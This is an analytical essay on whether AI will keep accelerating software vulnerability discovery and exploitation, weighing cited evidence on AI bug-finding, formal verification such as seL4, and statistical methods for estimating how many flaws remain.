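# Will AI Keep Getting Faster at Finding and Exploiting Software Vulnerabilities?

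## The argument and the terms it uses

A software vulnerability is a flaw in a program that lets someone break a security rule the program was meant to enforce, for example by reading another customer's records or taking over the machine. People have long looked for such flaws by reading code and running automated tests, and recently AI systems have begun finding them too. In late 2024 Big Sleep, a Google agent (an AI model that can use tools and work through many steps by itself), found an exploitable memory bug in the widely used database program SQLite. IBM, in *The front of the cyber kill chain just moved*, counts this as the first public case of its kind. AI has found many more flaws since, leading to a forecast that attacks on software will keep speeding up. The argument is that all software contains undiscovered flaws and that AI keeps getting better at finding them. The security-training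 company KnowBe4 states the second premise in *100,000+ New Vulnerabilities This Year and Most Will Be Zero-Days Exploited Faster*: "AI is only going to get better at finding vulnerabilities".

Better-known people have made similar forecasts, though usually not quite this one. Bruce Schneier, a security technologist who has written on the subject since at least 2018, wrote in *AIs Discovering Vulnerabilities* (2024) that AIs weren't very good at the job yet but were improving. He then described what would happen if they kept improving. Software makers would include the tools in their ordinary development kit and fix the easily findable flaws before releasing a product. New code would be secure, though old code would still be exposed, and eventually software vulnerabilities would be "a thing of the past", except for those that are hard to find. He called this "a reasonable extrapolation" but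 insisted that nobody was close to it yet. Fifteen months later he titled a post *LLMs are Getting a Lot Better and Faster at Finding and Exploiting Zero-Days* (2026). LLMs, or large language models, are the kind of AI behind nearly all of these results.

Thomas and Erin Ptacek went much further in *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked*, posted on 30 March 2026. The essay is written in the first person as Thomas, who spent fifteen years finding and exploiting vulnerabilities for a living. He expected agents to transform the work within months, in a "step function" rather than a slow climb, and thought the outcome "locked in". He argues that a leading model has already absorbed vast amounts of source code and the documented families of bugs, and that looking for a flaw is largely a search for places where a known family fits. An attempted exploit either works or doesn't, so the agent can check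 its own work, and it never gets bored. He also thinks that a scarcity of elite skills has protected most software up to now. The few people who had those skills went after browsers and phones, where the rewards were, and mostly left the routers, printers and databases of regional banks and hospitals alone. Those systems would lose that protection if expert attention became abundant.

None of the veteran researchers he consulted disputed the direction. One doubted that it would be so easy, because layered defences make exploits difficult even once the flaws are easy to find. Another pointed out that much of the technique is unwritten, so models may not be able to reproduce it. Jericho (2026), in *Vulnerability Research Isn't Cooked; It's Burned Beyond Recognition*, answered that layered defences do nothing to stop attacks on a simple flaw in a public website. Jericho, a self-described AI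 sceptic, also thought the direction was easy to agree on, and that the question was how fast things would move.

The security company Forescout concluded in 2026 that organisations should assume their systems contain unknown vulnerabilities that AI will find, whoever is running it. This is sound advice, since wrongly assuming that a system is safe may do much more harm than wasting some effort on a flaw that doesn't exist. But it isn't evidence that every system contains an unknown vulnerability.

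Schneier, Ptacek and Forescout have rather different outlooks. Schneier's ends with the flaws mostly gone. Ptacek describes a jump, which a plateau could follow. Forescout's advice depends only on the abilities AI already has. None of them goes as far as the popular argument that AI will keep getting faster at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities.

### One flaw, from writing to repair

Suppose a program asks for a name and reserves memory for twenty characters, but the programmer forgot to make it check the length. If someone types a thirty-character name, the program copies all thirty characters, and the last ten overwrite whatever was stored in the adjacent memory. Programmers call this a buffer overflow. Usually it causes a crash or some garbled text, and the mistake is just a bug. It is a vulnerability if the adjacent memory holds something that security depends on, because a stranger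 can then change what the program does by choosing what to type. One of Forescout's test tasks for AI models is a small file server with the same missing check.

The flaw exists from the day the programmer writes the line, and it may then sit there for years. Forescout mentions one that reportedly went unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system. CERT-EU, in *AI is changing the economics of vulnerability discovery. Defenders should adapt now*, explains the backlog by money: for decades searching was slow and expensive, and the market rewarded new features. (CERT-EU is the computer security team of the European Union's institutions.)

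Discovery happens when someone notices the flaw, whether an engineer at the company, an outside researcher, a criminal or, nowadays, an agent run by one of them. One established method is fuzzing, running a program on many automatically generated inputs and watching for crashes. A fuzzer would probably find the name flaw quickly, since an overlong string is an obvious input to try. Fuzzing is worse at finding flaws that appear only under an unusual combination of conditions.

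A well-meaning finder tells the maker privately. The maker confirms the flaw, writes a patch (here, the missing length check) and releases it, usually along with an entry in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, or CVE, the public catalogue that gives each known flaw a number. New copies of the program no longer have the flaw, but every machine running the old version still does, and the flaw is now public. ISRG (2026), a nonprofit that works on internet security, warns that attackers can compare the two versions to find the flaw. Large organisations usually take 30 to 60 days to patch, according to CERT-EU, because a hurried update can break other things. Some machines never get the update. Schneier (2026), in *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, gives the example of internet-connected devices that have no security team, some of which nobody can patch.

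### Finding, exploiting, breaking in

People use "AI hacking" loosely for several activities that take different skills. Vulnerability discovery is finding a flaw in a program, such as a missing length check. Exploit development is turning that flaw into an input or program that reliably achieves some unauthorised effect. A careless attempt would only crash the vulnerable program. Forescout tests these two skills separately and treats exploit development as the harder one. Intrusion is breaking into a live computer network and moving through it despite passwords, monitoring and people who may be watching.

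One system can do more than one of these. In 2026, Google's researchers found a server with an AI framework that both identified flaws and exploited them. The same server held separate scripts for use after the break-in, according to Rediff's *Google Detects First AI-Led Autonomous Cyberattack* (2026). But attackers don't always need a software flaw, since a stolen password is often enough. The incident-response firm Mandiant, cited by CERT-EU, found that attackers got in through an exploit in 32% of the intrusions it investigated in 2025. Exploits were the most common entry route, but better flaw-finding would not obviously have helped attackers in many of the other intrusions.

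A zero-day is a vulnerability for which the maker has not yet issued a fix. An n-day is one that is already public or patched but still open on machines that nobody has updated. A zero-day becomes an n-day when the patch comes out. An n-day takes an attacker much less work, because they only have to develop an exploit and don't also have to find the flaw.

Counts of "zero-days" are not always comparable, because sources define the term differently. When Forescout writes that an Anthropic project found thousands of zero-days, it means unpatched flaws, whether or not an attacker has ever used them. Google's yearly count includes only flaws that somebody used in an attack before a patch existed. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) reports 90 of these for 2025, compared with 78 in 2024 and 100 in 2023.

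CVE counts need similar care because they cover only the flaws people chose to register. Monthly entries rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August, according to Google figures that Help Net Security reported in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026). Part of any such rise comes from changes in how flaws are registered. Entries ran 46% above forecast in the first four months of the year, and Gamblin (2026), in *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update*, attributed almost all of the excess to two organisations that had greatly increased their output. The counts also miss some flaws, because cloud companies often repair those that AI has found in their own services without asking for a CVE number.

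Most registered flaws do not lead to an attack. A base rate is how often something has happened in comparable past cases, and Google's researchers observed exploitation of about one in 431 of the vulnerabilities disclosed in 2026, or 0.23%. Someone who knows nothing else about a new flaw might start from that rate. But the rate depends heavily on which cases are counted and who is observing them. The security firm VulnCheck found that attackers had used 14 of 1,061 flaws attributed to AI-assisted discovery, or 1.3%, as Infosecurity Magazine reported in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows*. That roughly matched VulnCheck's rate for all vulnerabilities and is more than five times Google's. Google listed 141 exploited flaws in eight months, while VulnCheck listed nearly 500 in six, which may account for much of the gap.

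### The argument in steps

Written out, the forecast runs:

1. Every software system contains undiscovered vulnerabilities.
2. AI has become better at finding and exploiting them.
3. Trends of this kind usually persist.
4. So AI will find and exploit vulnerabilities ever faster.

The conclusion requires a large supply of undiscovered flaws, or that programmers add new ones as quickly as others find them. Step 1 guarantees neither, because it would be true even if every system held exactly one undiscovered flaw, and a good enough searcher would then soon have nothing left to find. ISRG takes the number of flaws in a given program to be finite for practical purposes, so each repair lowers it by one, while any later change to the code, including a repair, may raise it again. The argument also doesn't need the word "every" in step 1. ISRG mentions rare projects, built and tested with unusual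 care, in which language models don't find much. A few of those would refute step 1 as it stands but would barely affect the forecast.

Step 2 combines two skills that could improve at different speeds. Most of the evidence for it comes from tests, including measures of the time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a given probability, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Test scores alone don't show that the same ability works against systems that people are defending.

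Step 3 appeals to a base rate, and it's the step people most often leave unstated. Google's researchers, for instance, expect the growth in both disclosures and exploitation to continue in the short to medium term, as ITPro reported in *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (2026). But the word "usually" leaves open which past trends belong in the comparison: earlier AI test scores, earlier tools for finding bugs, or technologies in general. Schneier wrote in April 2026 that nobody knows whether the improvement will continue or when it will level off. A trend can also continue at a slower pace, which was Jericho's complaint.

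By step 4, the argument has changed subject. The claim that AI will keep improving at the recent rate is stronger than the claim that it will improve. Neither implies that people will find more flaws each year, because flaws may become scarcer faster than the searchers improve; Schneier himself now predicts that the number found will rise and then fall. Finding more flaws also needn't lead to more successful attacks, because it matters who finds them. Google itself reported 401 of the 433 vulnerabilities fixed in its Chrome browser in July 2026, according to The Business Times' *AI finding twice as many cyber flaws in 2026 as it did* (2026). Attackers can no longer use those flaws against users who install the update.

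### Four meanings of "faster"

The last word of the conclusion is also ambiguous. The obvious reading is more flaws a year. CVE counts support that reading, with the reservations above, and so do reports to the security mailing list of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. According to *Significant raise of reports* (wtarreau, 2026), the list went from two or three reports a week about two years earlier to perhaps ten a week, and then to five to ten a day by March 2026. More reports don't necessarily mean more flaws found, since the first increase was entirely AI-generated junk, but most of the recent reports are correct.

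A second meaning of "faster" is less time or money per flaw. The researcher Sean Heelan found a previously unknown flaw in the Linux kernel by running an OpenAI model a hundred times, which IBM says cost about $116 in total. Bloomberg Opinion's *Fears of an AI cyber apocalypse are a bit premature* cites a Microsoft tool that took an average of 22 minutes and $3.60 to verify each suspected flaw in the same kernel. These prices aren't comparable, because Heelan's covers a whole search but leaves out his own time, while Microsoft's covers only checking a flaw that something else had already flagged.

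Other flaws are harder to find. In his February 2026 post, Schneier quoted Anthropic's account of running its model Claude Opus 4.6 on projects that fuzzers had already tested for millions of hours of computing time. Anthropic said the model found serious vulnerabilities, a few of them decades old. Anthropic was describing its own product, and age alone is weak evidence of difficulty, since a flaw can survive for decades because nobody looked for it. But people had already searched these projects at length with the standard tool, which makes this example better than most.

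The fourth meaning is a shorter wait between disclosure and attack, and published figures for it vary widely. VulnCheck's median time from a CVE's publication to its listing as a known exploited vulnerability fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. An adviser at the security firm Recorded Future told Bloomberg that attackers' average time to exploit a flaw fell from 72 hours to 24. CERT-EU cites a Google estimate that the mean fell from 63 days in 2018 to minus seven, which is possible because some attacks begin before any patch exists. CERT-EU concludes that exploitation typically precedes the patch, but a mean can't show that, because a modest number of attacks that started long beforehand would pull it below zero. VulnCheck's data are less alarming, since the share of exploited flaws with evidence of attack on or before the day of publication fell from 28.93% to 23.43%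 while the median wait shortened.

So even one meaning of "faster" can yield two answers, and the four meanings can also yield different answers. Schneier expects AI to clear away the obvious flaws first, leaving subtle ones that take more computing to find. AI would then be finding harder flaws, but fewer of them each year and at a higher cost for each. The wait before an attack can shorten without any change in discovery, because an n-day needs only an exploit. Google's researchers suggest that something like this accounts for most of the growth in exploitation during 2026, with attackers possibly using AI to study patches and announcements for flaws that other people had already found.

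## Whether every software system contains undiscovered vulnerabilities

The first step of the argument has two versions. The strict version is that every software system contains undiscovered vulnerabilities, and the statistical version is that nearly every large system in use does. The forecast depends only on the statistical version. People who argue for the strict version usually cite computability theory, the branch of mathematics that studies which questions a computer can answer at all.

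### What the mathematics rules out

The halting problem, which goes back to a 1936 paper by Alan Turing, is to decide whether a given program will eventually stop on a given input or run forever. No program can decide this correctly in every case. If a checker could do so, a programmer could use it in a second program that reads the text of any program and checks whether that program would stop when given its own text as input. The second program would then do the opposite, running forever if the answer is "stops" and stopping if the answer is "runs forever". Given its own text, the second program would stop if and only if it didn't stop, so the checker can't exist.

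H. G. Rice generalised this in 1953. Rice's theorem says that no general method can correctly decide, for all programs, any property of what a program does (as opposed to how its text looks) that some programs have and others lack. Being vulnerable is such a property. If we add the unchecked copy of a name from the earlier example after the last line of a harmless program, the combined program is vulnerable exactly when the original part eventually finishes, because otherwise it never reaches the bad line. A perfect vulnerability detector would therefore solve the halting problem.

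The theorem limits general methods for detecting vulnerabilities, but any number of programs could still have none. In fact, it implies that some have none, because if every program were vulnerable, a detector that always answered "vulnerable" would always be right, and the question would be decidable. It is also still possible to prove that a particular program is safe. A tool can even be designed never to approve an unsafe program, provided it is allowed to give up on hard cases or reject some safe programs.

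Spring (2023) nevertheless uses these results in *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* to argue that the supply of vulnerabilities is essentially unlimited in practice. He treats a running program as a series of states, some of which break the security policy. A function that labelled every state of every program as secure or insecure would have to determine how many states each program has, and therefore whether the program ever stops, so no such function can exist.

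Spring has two replies to the objection that real computers have finite memory, while the halting problem in its strict form applies only to machines with unlimited memory. First, a program connected to a network or a keyboard can keep receiving input indefinitely, so he thinks the unlimited machine is the better model of it. Second, even an isolated program with 3.5 gigabytes of memory has more than 10^8,000,000,000 possible states, whereas cryptographers consider about 10^77 possibilities too many to search. Verification tools can describe many states in a single statement, but in his example this reduces the number only to roughly 10^1,028,912. He concludes that "there will always be more vulnerabilities in a given piece of software".

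That doesn't follow. A program may have too many states for anyone to check one by one, but that doesn't mean it can reach an insecure one. Nobody can check every whole number, yet a one-line proof establishes that doubling any of them gives an even number. Spring also treats "undecidable" as another word for "uncountable", which is a mistake because the standard example of an undecidable set, the programs that eventually stop, is countable. His practical advice, to patch quickly and build networks that can tolerate a break-in, would still be good if the supply of vulnerabilities were merely large. He leaves open whether defenders can make the next flaw cost more to find than it is worth to an attacker.

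In *Vulnerability Abundance*, Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos (2026) describe a program they wrote to have infinitely many vulnerabilities. Their "Vulnerability Factory" is 622 lines of C, a language that leaves memory checks to the programmer. It starts with eleven deliberate flaws of familiar kinds, and each run writes and compiles a new module containing five more. A counter makes every module slightly different. For instance, the buffer in module n has room for 16 + n characters. After k runs there are 11 + 5k flaws, so the total can grow without limit. They argue that each flaw would qualify for its own CVE entry because each module is a separate component that somebody could patch without touching the others.

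One could raise three minor objections to this: all the overflows arguably have one root cause, the program has only eleven flaws before anyone runs it, and the counter in the C version would run out after about 10.7 billion overflows. Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos answer each of these, replying to the last that the mathematical version of the program has a counter with no limit. But even if they are right on every point, their theorem shows only that all possible software, taken together, contains infinitely many vulnerabilities. It doesn't show what proportion of software is flawed, because it would be just as easy to write a program that generated an endless series of harmless modules, each printing a different number. They say themselves that it may be possible to find and patch every vulnerability in a particular well-engineered program.

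### seL4 and CompCert

The best candidate for such a program is seL4, a small operating-system kernel. A kernel is the part of an operating system that has full control of the hardware and keeps other programs apart. On 29 July 2009, seL4's developers completed a machine-checked proof that its C code does only what its specification allows. Heiser (2026), who works at the university that now houses the seL4 team, reports in *seL4* that verifying 8,500 lines of code took 11 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. An overflow like the one in the name example is impossible in the code that the proof covers.

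A program can match its specification and still be insecure if the specification permits something it shouldn't. So the team also proved that the specification lets the kernel stop one program from reading another's data without authorisation, tampering with that data, or starving the other program of resources. These further proofs don't yet cover every type of processor or every configuration.

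All of these proofs depend on assumptions. Klein (2009) assumed that the compiler, assembly code, start-up code, cache management and hardware were all correct. A later proof covered the compiled machine code, which removed the need to trust the compiler on some processors. According to the seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume*, the code still assumed to be correct includes about 340 lines of assembly (instructions written for one kind of processor) and 1,200 lines of start-up code. The proofs also assume that any devices that write to memory without going through the processor are absent or well behaved. The confidentiality proof does not cover timing channels, through which an observer infers a secret from how long an operation takes.

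People have since found flaws in these places. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 13.0.0 Release* describes a crash in the cache-management code on 64-bit Arm processors, and *seL4 Version 14.0.0 Release* (2025) describes another crash. Both affected only unverified configurations. Heiser wrote in March 2026 that a verified seL4 kernel cannot crash if the proof's assumptions hold. Four months later, *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) disclosed a critical crash that affected verified configurations on 32-bit Arm. The flaw was present in all previous versions, and the proof did not rule it out because it assumed that cache maintenance was correct. The same release fixed a less serious flaw in how the kernel switches between programs, which the proof had also assumed to be correct. It also fixed a critical flaw in an unverified configuration that let an attacker run code with the kernel's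 full privileges.

People are also using AI to look for flaws in seL4. For the next release, the developers audited code that the proofs don't cover, and the seL4 Foundation thanks Anthropic in *seL4 News* for reporting a number of the issues.

If seL4's proofs are sound, any flaws should lie outside what the team proved, and all of these disclosures do. That is a remarkable record for a kernel that people have used and studied for 17 years. But someone running a verified configuration in 2025 still had a kernel that the right program could crash, and didn't know it. seL4 therefore refutes the strict claim that every system contains undiscovered vulnerabilities if "system" means the proved code under its stated assumptions, but supports it if "system" means the whole running machine. June Andronick, a leader of the verification work, warns in *What's verified, what's not, and what does it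 mean?* that "verified" doesn't imply zero bugs.

CompCert, a C compiler developed by Xavier Leroy and colleagues in France, is the other well-known case. A compiler translates source code into machine instructions, and a translation mistake can put a flaw into a program whose source code is correct. Leroy's team proved that the machine code CompCert produces behaves as the C source prescribes, assuming their mathematical descriptions of C and the processor are accurate. In 2011 Xuejun Yang and colleagues tested a number of compilers on huge numbers of randomly generated programs. They found errors in every compiler, but CompCert's were in parts that the proof didn't then cover, and it had none of the errors they found in the middle stages of the others. CompCert's guarantee is narrower than seL4's because it doesn't cover the programmer's own mistakes, such as forgetting the length check.

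### Whose rule?

Whether a behaviour counts as a vulnerability depends on the rule the software is meant to enforce, and different owners can reasonably have different rules. Spring's example is a DNS server, a machine that looks up the numerical address behind a website's name. Some organisations run one as a public service, so anyone may query it. Others run the same software only for their staff, so answering a stranger's query violates their rule. Nobody could tell from the code which rule applies.

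Similarly, only a program with certain powers over memory could trigger the crash in verified seL4 configurations, and the two standard frameworks for building systems on seL4 don't grant those powers. A system built with either framework contained the faulty code, but its ordinary components couldn't trigger the crash.

Whether the strict premise holds therefore depends on the rule chosen. Practically every system, including seL4, is vulnerable under a demanding enough rule, such as that no secret may ever leak through timing, and none is vulnerable under a lax enough one. Heiser points out that nobody can prove a specification has all the properties people expect of it, because those expectations are informal. An owner's rule also usually covers the whole system, while the proofs cover only parts of it. In the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts* (2026), Anjana Rajan, a former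 White House cyber official, observes that each component may behave exactly as proven while the whole system remains unpredictable.

So the strict form is either false or true by a choice of definitions, and neither is much use to a forecaster.

### The premise as a base rate

The statistical form of the claim is empirical, and a simple calculation shows how far a record of audits could support it. Suppose auditors examine n systems and find an undiscovered vulnerability in every one. If a share p of all systems were flawless and the auditors had picked theirs at random, the chance of meeting no flawless system would be (1 − p)^n. The largest p that keeps this chance at 5% or more is the 95% upper bound on the flawless share. Setting (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is very close to 3/n once n is more than a few dozen, because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly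 3. For 50 systems the bound is about 6%. Lowering it to 1% would take about 300 audits, each of which found a vulnerability.

Finding vulnerabilities in all fifty systems examined still leaves open the possibility that as many as one system in seventeen has none. The result falls well short of showing that every system has vulnerabilities, but it is enough to support the forecast.

The arithmetic requires a count of systems, but most published figures count flaws. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked by a human* reports that Anthropic ran its model Claude Mythos Preview on 281 open-source projects and got 23,019 candidate vulnerabilities. Outside firms reviewed 1,900 of them and confirmed 1,726. We can't put n = 281 into the formula, because these totals don't show how many projects had at least one confirmed flaw. The average is 82 candidates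 per project, but nearly all of them could have come from a few dozen projects.

The larger problem is that auditors don't choose software at random. They tend to pick software that is important, popular or already under suspicion, and they need access to the code, so open-source projects are easier to include than factory controllers. Audits that find nothing are also less likely to be announced. *Mythos and Cybersecurity* criticizes Anthropic for showing the public "a highlight reel of spectacular successes" without reporting how often the model wrongly flagged sound code. Many products may also share one flawed library, in which case they aren't independent evidence. All of this would make flaws look more universal than they are.

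Other biases run the opposite way, because auditors favour popular projects, which have often had years of attention that obscure software probably hasn't. OpenBSD, where Anthropic found the 27-year-old flaw, is known mainly for its security. The maintainers of curl, a tool for transferring data over the internet, claim that hardly any other project goes further on security. *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026) reports that *Claude Mythos* found a flaw there as well. Projects that take less care presumably have more flaws.

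It is hard to say which way the sample leans overall, and no formula can correct for it.

An audit can show that a flaw is present, but an audit that finds nothing may have missed one. When an audit does find a flaw, it shows that the system had an undiscovered flaw until then. After the repair, the system may have no flaws left or hundreds, and estimating how many is a separate problem.

Size is the better reason to believe the statistical form of the claim. Suppose, for illustration, that each thousand lines of code independently has a 99% chance of containing no vulnerability. A program of 10,000 lines would then have about a 90% chance of being free of vulnerabilities. For a program of ten million lines, the chance would be 0.99 to the power of 10,000, which is effectively zero. If the code were a hundred times cleaner, with a 99.99% chance for each thousand lines, the large program's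 chance would be about 37%. So a small program could plausibly be free of vulnerabilities, but a mainstream operating system, with tens of millions of lines, would need code far better than anyone now writes at that scale.

### Years or decades

Two developments could make even the statistical form false. One is the spread of memory-safe languages such as Rust, Java and Python, which prevent most memory errors, either by refusing to compile a risky program or by checking each access as the program runs. Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos cite reports from Google and Microsoft that memory errors cause about 70% of the two companies' vulnerabilities. Changing languages wouldn't remove the other 30% or so. Rust doesn't stop a programmer from passing a stranger's text to the operating system as a command, or from forgetting to check who is asking for a file. A system with a hundred flaws would still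 have about thirty, so the premise would still be true of it.

Verification can go further, but it takes a lot of work. At seL4's rate, ten million lines would take about 13,000 person-years. That estimate is optimistic, because Heiser reports that the effort grows with the square of the specification's size, so a specification ten times as long takes about a hundred times the work. Progress on seL4 has also been slow. The confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm processors came only in 2026, and the verification still applies only to seL4 running on a single processor core.

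Heiser is more hopeful about systems made of many small components. In one of his group's designs, most components have fewer than 500 lines of code, and because seL4 isolates them, people can verify each one separately. Early trials suggest that automated tools could do the verification. Carmakers and defence agencies already use seL4, so verified components in ordinary products are at most years away.

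Whether whole systems could follow as quickly depends largely on AI. A commenter on LWN, a Linux news site, called verification "obscenely impractical for anything bigger than a microkernel" but thought language models might one day do most of the work. Another replied that specifications and proof checkers can have bugs too. Anthropic says that its models can help produce new software with far fewer security bugs, but this is a developer's claim about its own product, and it doesn't mean the software would have none. Still, proof is unusually well suited to automation because a small, trusted program can check a proof even if the system that wrote it is unreliable. If AI greatly reduced the work of writing proofs, the figure of 13,000 person-years would no longer be a useful guide.

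Even if proofs became easy to produce, people would still have to decide what the software should guarantee and replace what is already running. The statistical premise is about systems in use, which include old routers and hospital machines that nobody has updated in years. Decades therefore seems the safer guess for "nearly every large system", even if the best new software reaches that point much sooner.

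## How the number of remaining vulnerabilities is estimated

Nearly every large system may contain undiscovered vulnerabilities, but the forecast also depends on how many there are. A supply that looks ample at today's pace can run out quickly if the pace keeps doubling. Suppose people find ten flaws in a program this year and twice as many each year after that, while nobody adds new ones. If the program started with 100 flaws, they would run out in the fourth year, and even 10,000 would last only until the tenth. Since Spring's argument for an unlimited supply fails, researchers have to estimate the number from the pattern of discoveries so far.

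### Sparse or dense

About a decade ago, Schneier asked in *The Atlantic* whether software vulnerabilities are sparse or dense. Aggarwal and Singh, in *The New Era of AI Vulnerability Discovery*, illustrate the difference with one program that has 6 flaws and another that has 6,000. Fixing one flaw removes a sixth of the total in the first program but less than 0.02% in the second, where an attacker who loses that flaw can look for another.

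Density also affects how often attackers and defenders find the same flaws. If there are only six flaws, two people who each find three will probably have at least one in common, so a defender's repairs often remove a flaw that an attacker had found or would soon have found. If there are 6,000 equally findable flaws, two people who each find ten will almost certainly have none in common. In practice, some flaws are easier to find than others, and if everyone finds the easy ones first, repairing those can hurt attackers a good deal even when thousands of harder ones remain.

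Aggarwal and Singh add that the effect of flaw density compounds when an attacker has to get through several machines in a row. If each of five machines has a 90% chance of having a usable flaw, independently of the others, the attacker has a 59% chance of getting through all five. At 10% per machine, the chance is one in 100,000. A long chain of defences therefore gives much less protection when flaws are dense, but they go too far in claiming that the attacker's chance stays high however many steps there are. At 90% per machine, it falls to about 12% over twenty machines.

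### Capture-recapture

The security analyst Dan Geer suggested measuring density with a method that biologists use to count animals. In Aggarwal and Singh's example, a biologist catches 41 frogs in a pond, marks them and releases them. A week later the biologist catches 62 frogs, 6 of them marked. If the second catch is a fair sample, about 6/62 of all the frogs in the pond are marked. Since 41 frogs are marked, the pond holds about 41 × 62 / 6, or 424 frogs.

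For software, two separate searches replace the two catches. Suppose one team finds 40 flaws, another finds 30, and 12 flaws are on both lists. The first team found 12 of the second team's 30 flaws, or 40%. If it also found 40% of all the flaws, there are 40 / 0.4 = 100 in total. Together the teams have found 40 + 30 − 12 = 58, so 42 remain undiscovered. A larger overlap suggests that fewer flaws remain. If the lists shared 20 flaws, the estimated total would be 40 × 30 / 20 = 60, and the teams would have found 50 of them, leaving 10.

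Chance alone can change the estimate considerably when the overlap is small. With 9 flaws in common instead of 12, the estimate would be 133, and with 15 it would be 80.

The more serious problem is that the formula assumes a flaw on the first list is no more likely than any other flaw to be on the second. It usually is more likely, because some flaws are easier to find than others. Suppose a program has 50 easy flaws and 50 hard ones, and each search has a 70% chance of finding any easy flaw and a 10% chance of finding any hard one. Each search would find about 40 flaws, with about 25 in common. The estimate would be 40 × 40 / 25 = 64, well below the true total of 100.

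Shared blind spots are an extreme form of this. Two AI models trained on much the same code and documented bugs may both be good at spotting missing length checks and both miss the same subtler mistakes. If both models can detect only the same 50 of the 100 flaws, and one finds 40 of those while the other finds 30, their lists should share about 24. The estimate would then be 50, which is correct for the flaws the models can detect but leaves out the other 50. A human expert or a very different tool might reveal the problem, but a third model with the same training wouldn't.

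Other mistakes make the estimate too high. If one team reads the code that handles images and another reads the network code, they will find few of the same flaws, even if there are few flaws in total. The estimate will also be too high if nobody notices that two differently worded reports describe the same flaw, or if both lists contain false alarms. If two similar models searched the same code and somebody checked their reports, a high estimate would therefore be stronger evidence that there are many flaws than a low estimate would be that there are few.

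Organisers can also plant flaws in a program and measure what share of them a search finds. DARPA, the US military's research agency, did something similar in its AI Cyber Challenge, where automated systems looked for synthetic flaws in important open-source projects. According to Aggarwal and Singh, the best systems found 37% of the planted flaws in the 2024 semifinals and 86% in the final a year later, along with 18 real flaws. The planted flaws were probably easier to find than real ones that had survived years of review. If the systems were equally good at finding both kinds, those 18 would be 86% of the real flaws and only about three would remain in all the projects, which is hard to believe of large programs.

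### When each search removes what it finds

Researchers can release frogs after marking them, but people usually repair a software flaw once they know about it. A variant of the method allows for this by comparing two searches of equal effort, with repairs in between. It assumes that each search finds the same share of the flaws present at the time. Aggarwal and Singh imagine a first team that finds 80 flaws and a second that finds 60. The second team finds a quarter fewer, so the first must have found a quarter of the original flaws, which puts the original total at 320. In general, the estimate is the first count squared, divided by the difference between the two counts.

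They then imagine an AI system that finds 800 flaws on its first pass and 720 on its second. This raises the estimate to 8,000, which is 25 times the earlier one, for what they treat as the same software. The example illustrates how a weak method can seem to have found most of the flaws when it has only found most of those it is able to find. But the example is hypothetical, so it can't support their conclusion that vulnerabilities are dense. The estimate is also very sensitive to the second number. If the second pass had found 760 flaws, the estimate would have doubled to 16,000.

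Aggarwal and Singh, of the security company HackerOne, also offer some real evidence. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 spent two weeks on the Firefox browser and produced 112 reports, and Mozilla, Firefox's maker, confirmed 22 of the flaws as CVEs. Earlier searchers had clearly missed many flaws, even though people had examined the browser for decades. But the formula can't be applied to this result, because it requires two catches and this was only one. Aggarwal and Singh also point out that a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, turned far more Firefox flaws into working exploits than Opus did. Both models started with the same flaws, however, so the comparison measures exploit development and can't be used to estimate how many flaws are left.

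### The chance that the next find is new

Fuzzing provides far more data than two lists of flaws, since a fuzzer can run many millions of inputs in a day. In *STADS* (Software Testing and Analysis as Discovery of Species), Böhme (2018) analyzed fuzzing with the statistics that ecologists use to estimate how many species live in a forest. Each input is like a captured animal, and its species is the path it takes through the program's code, together with whether it causes a crash.

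The central idea is the Good-Turing estimator, which goes back to Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good. Suppose a fuzzer has run a million inputs, and 20 of them each followed a path through the program that no other input did. If a randomly chosen input had been run last, it would have revealed a new path only if it was one of those 20, so the chance was 20 in a million. The chance that the next input will reveal a new path is about the same.

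The same calculation could apply to AI reports on a fixed version of a program. If searchers produce 100 confirmed reports, and 30 of them describe flaws that no other report describes, there is roughly a 30% chance that the next confirmed report will describe a new flaw. Duplicate reports are evidence that the supply of undiscovered flaws is running down.

Böhme demonstrated the method by running the fuzzer AFL for a week on libjpeg-turbo, a library many browsers use to read images. After twelve hours, AFL had run 63.6 million inputs, and 447 paths through the program had each been taken by only one input. Dividing 447 by 63.6 million gives about a seven-in-a-million chance that the next input would take a new path. At AFL's speed, that meant a new path about every minute and a half. After a full day and 124.8 million inputs, only 95 paths had been taken exactly once, and the expected wait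 for a new path had risen to 15 minutes.

A related formula, Chao1, estimates how many paths the fuzzer hasn't yet taken. It squares the number of paths seen once and divides by twice the number seen twice. After twelve hours these numbers were 447 and 70, so the estimate was 447² / (2 × 70), or about 1,427 unseen paths. Adding the paths already found gives an estimated total, which changed as the week went on:

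| Time | Inputs run | Paths found | Estimated total | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 63.6 million | 4,944 | about 6,400 | 0 |
| 1 day | 124.8 million | about 5,100 | about 5,200 | 0 |
| 7 days | 973 million | 5,392 | 5,408 | 0 |

The one-day estimate suggested that AFL had found about 98% of the paths it could ever find. AFL then found nearly 300 more, exceeding the estimated total. Böhme tested the method on six programs, with a total of more than eight months of fuzzing, and found that the estimates generally improved as the fuzzer ran longer. The estimates are useful for deciding when to stop, but even a good one can be wrong about the last few percent, where the difficult flaws are likely to be.

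Böhme says the results hold only for the inputs this fuzzer can generate from its starting files and its rules for altering them. The run could also detect only the errors that its crash-detection tool recognises, which were mainly memory errors. If a program fails to check who is requesting a file, it releases the file without crashing, so the run would have missed that mistake however many inputs it tried. Attackers also don't choose inputs at random, and someone who reads the code may quickly find an input that the fuzzer would hardly ever generate. A week without a crash therefore means that this fuzzer is unlikely to find one soon, not that libjpeg-turbo has no flaws.

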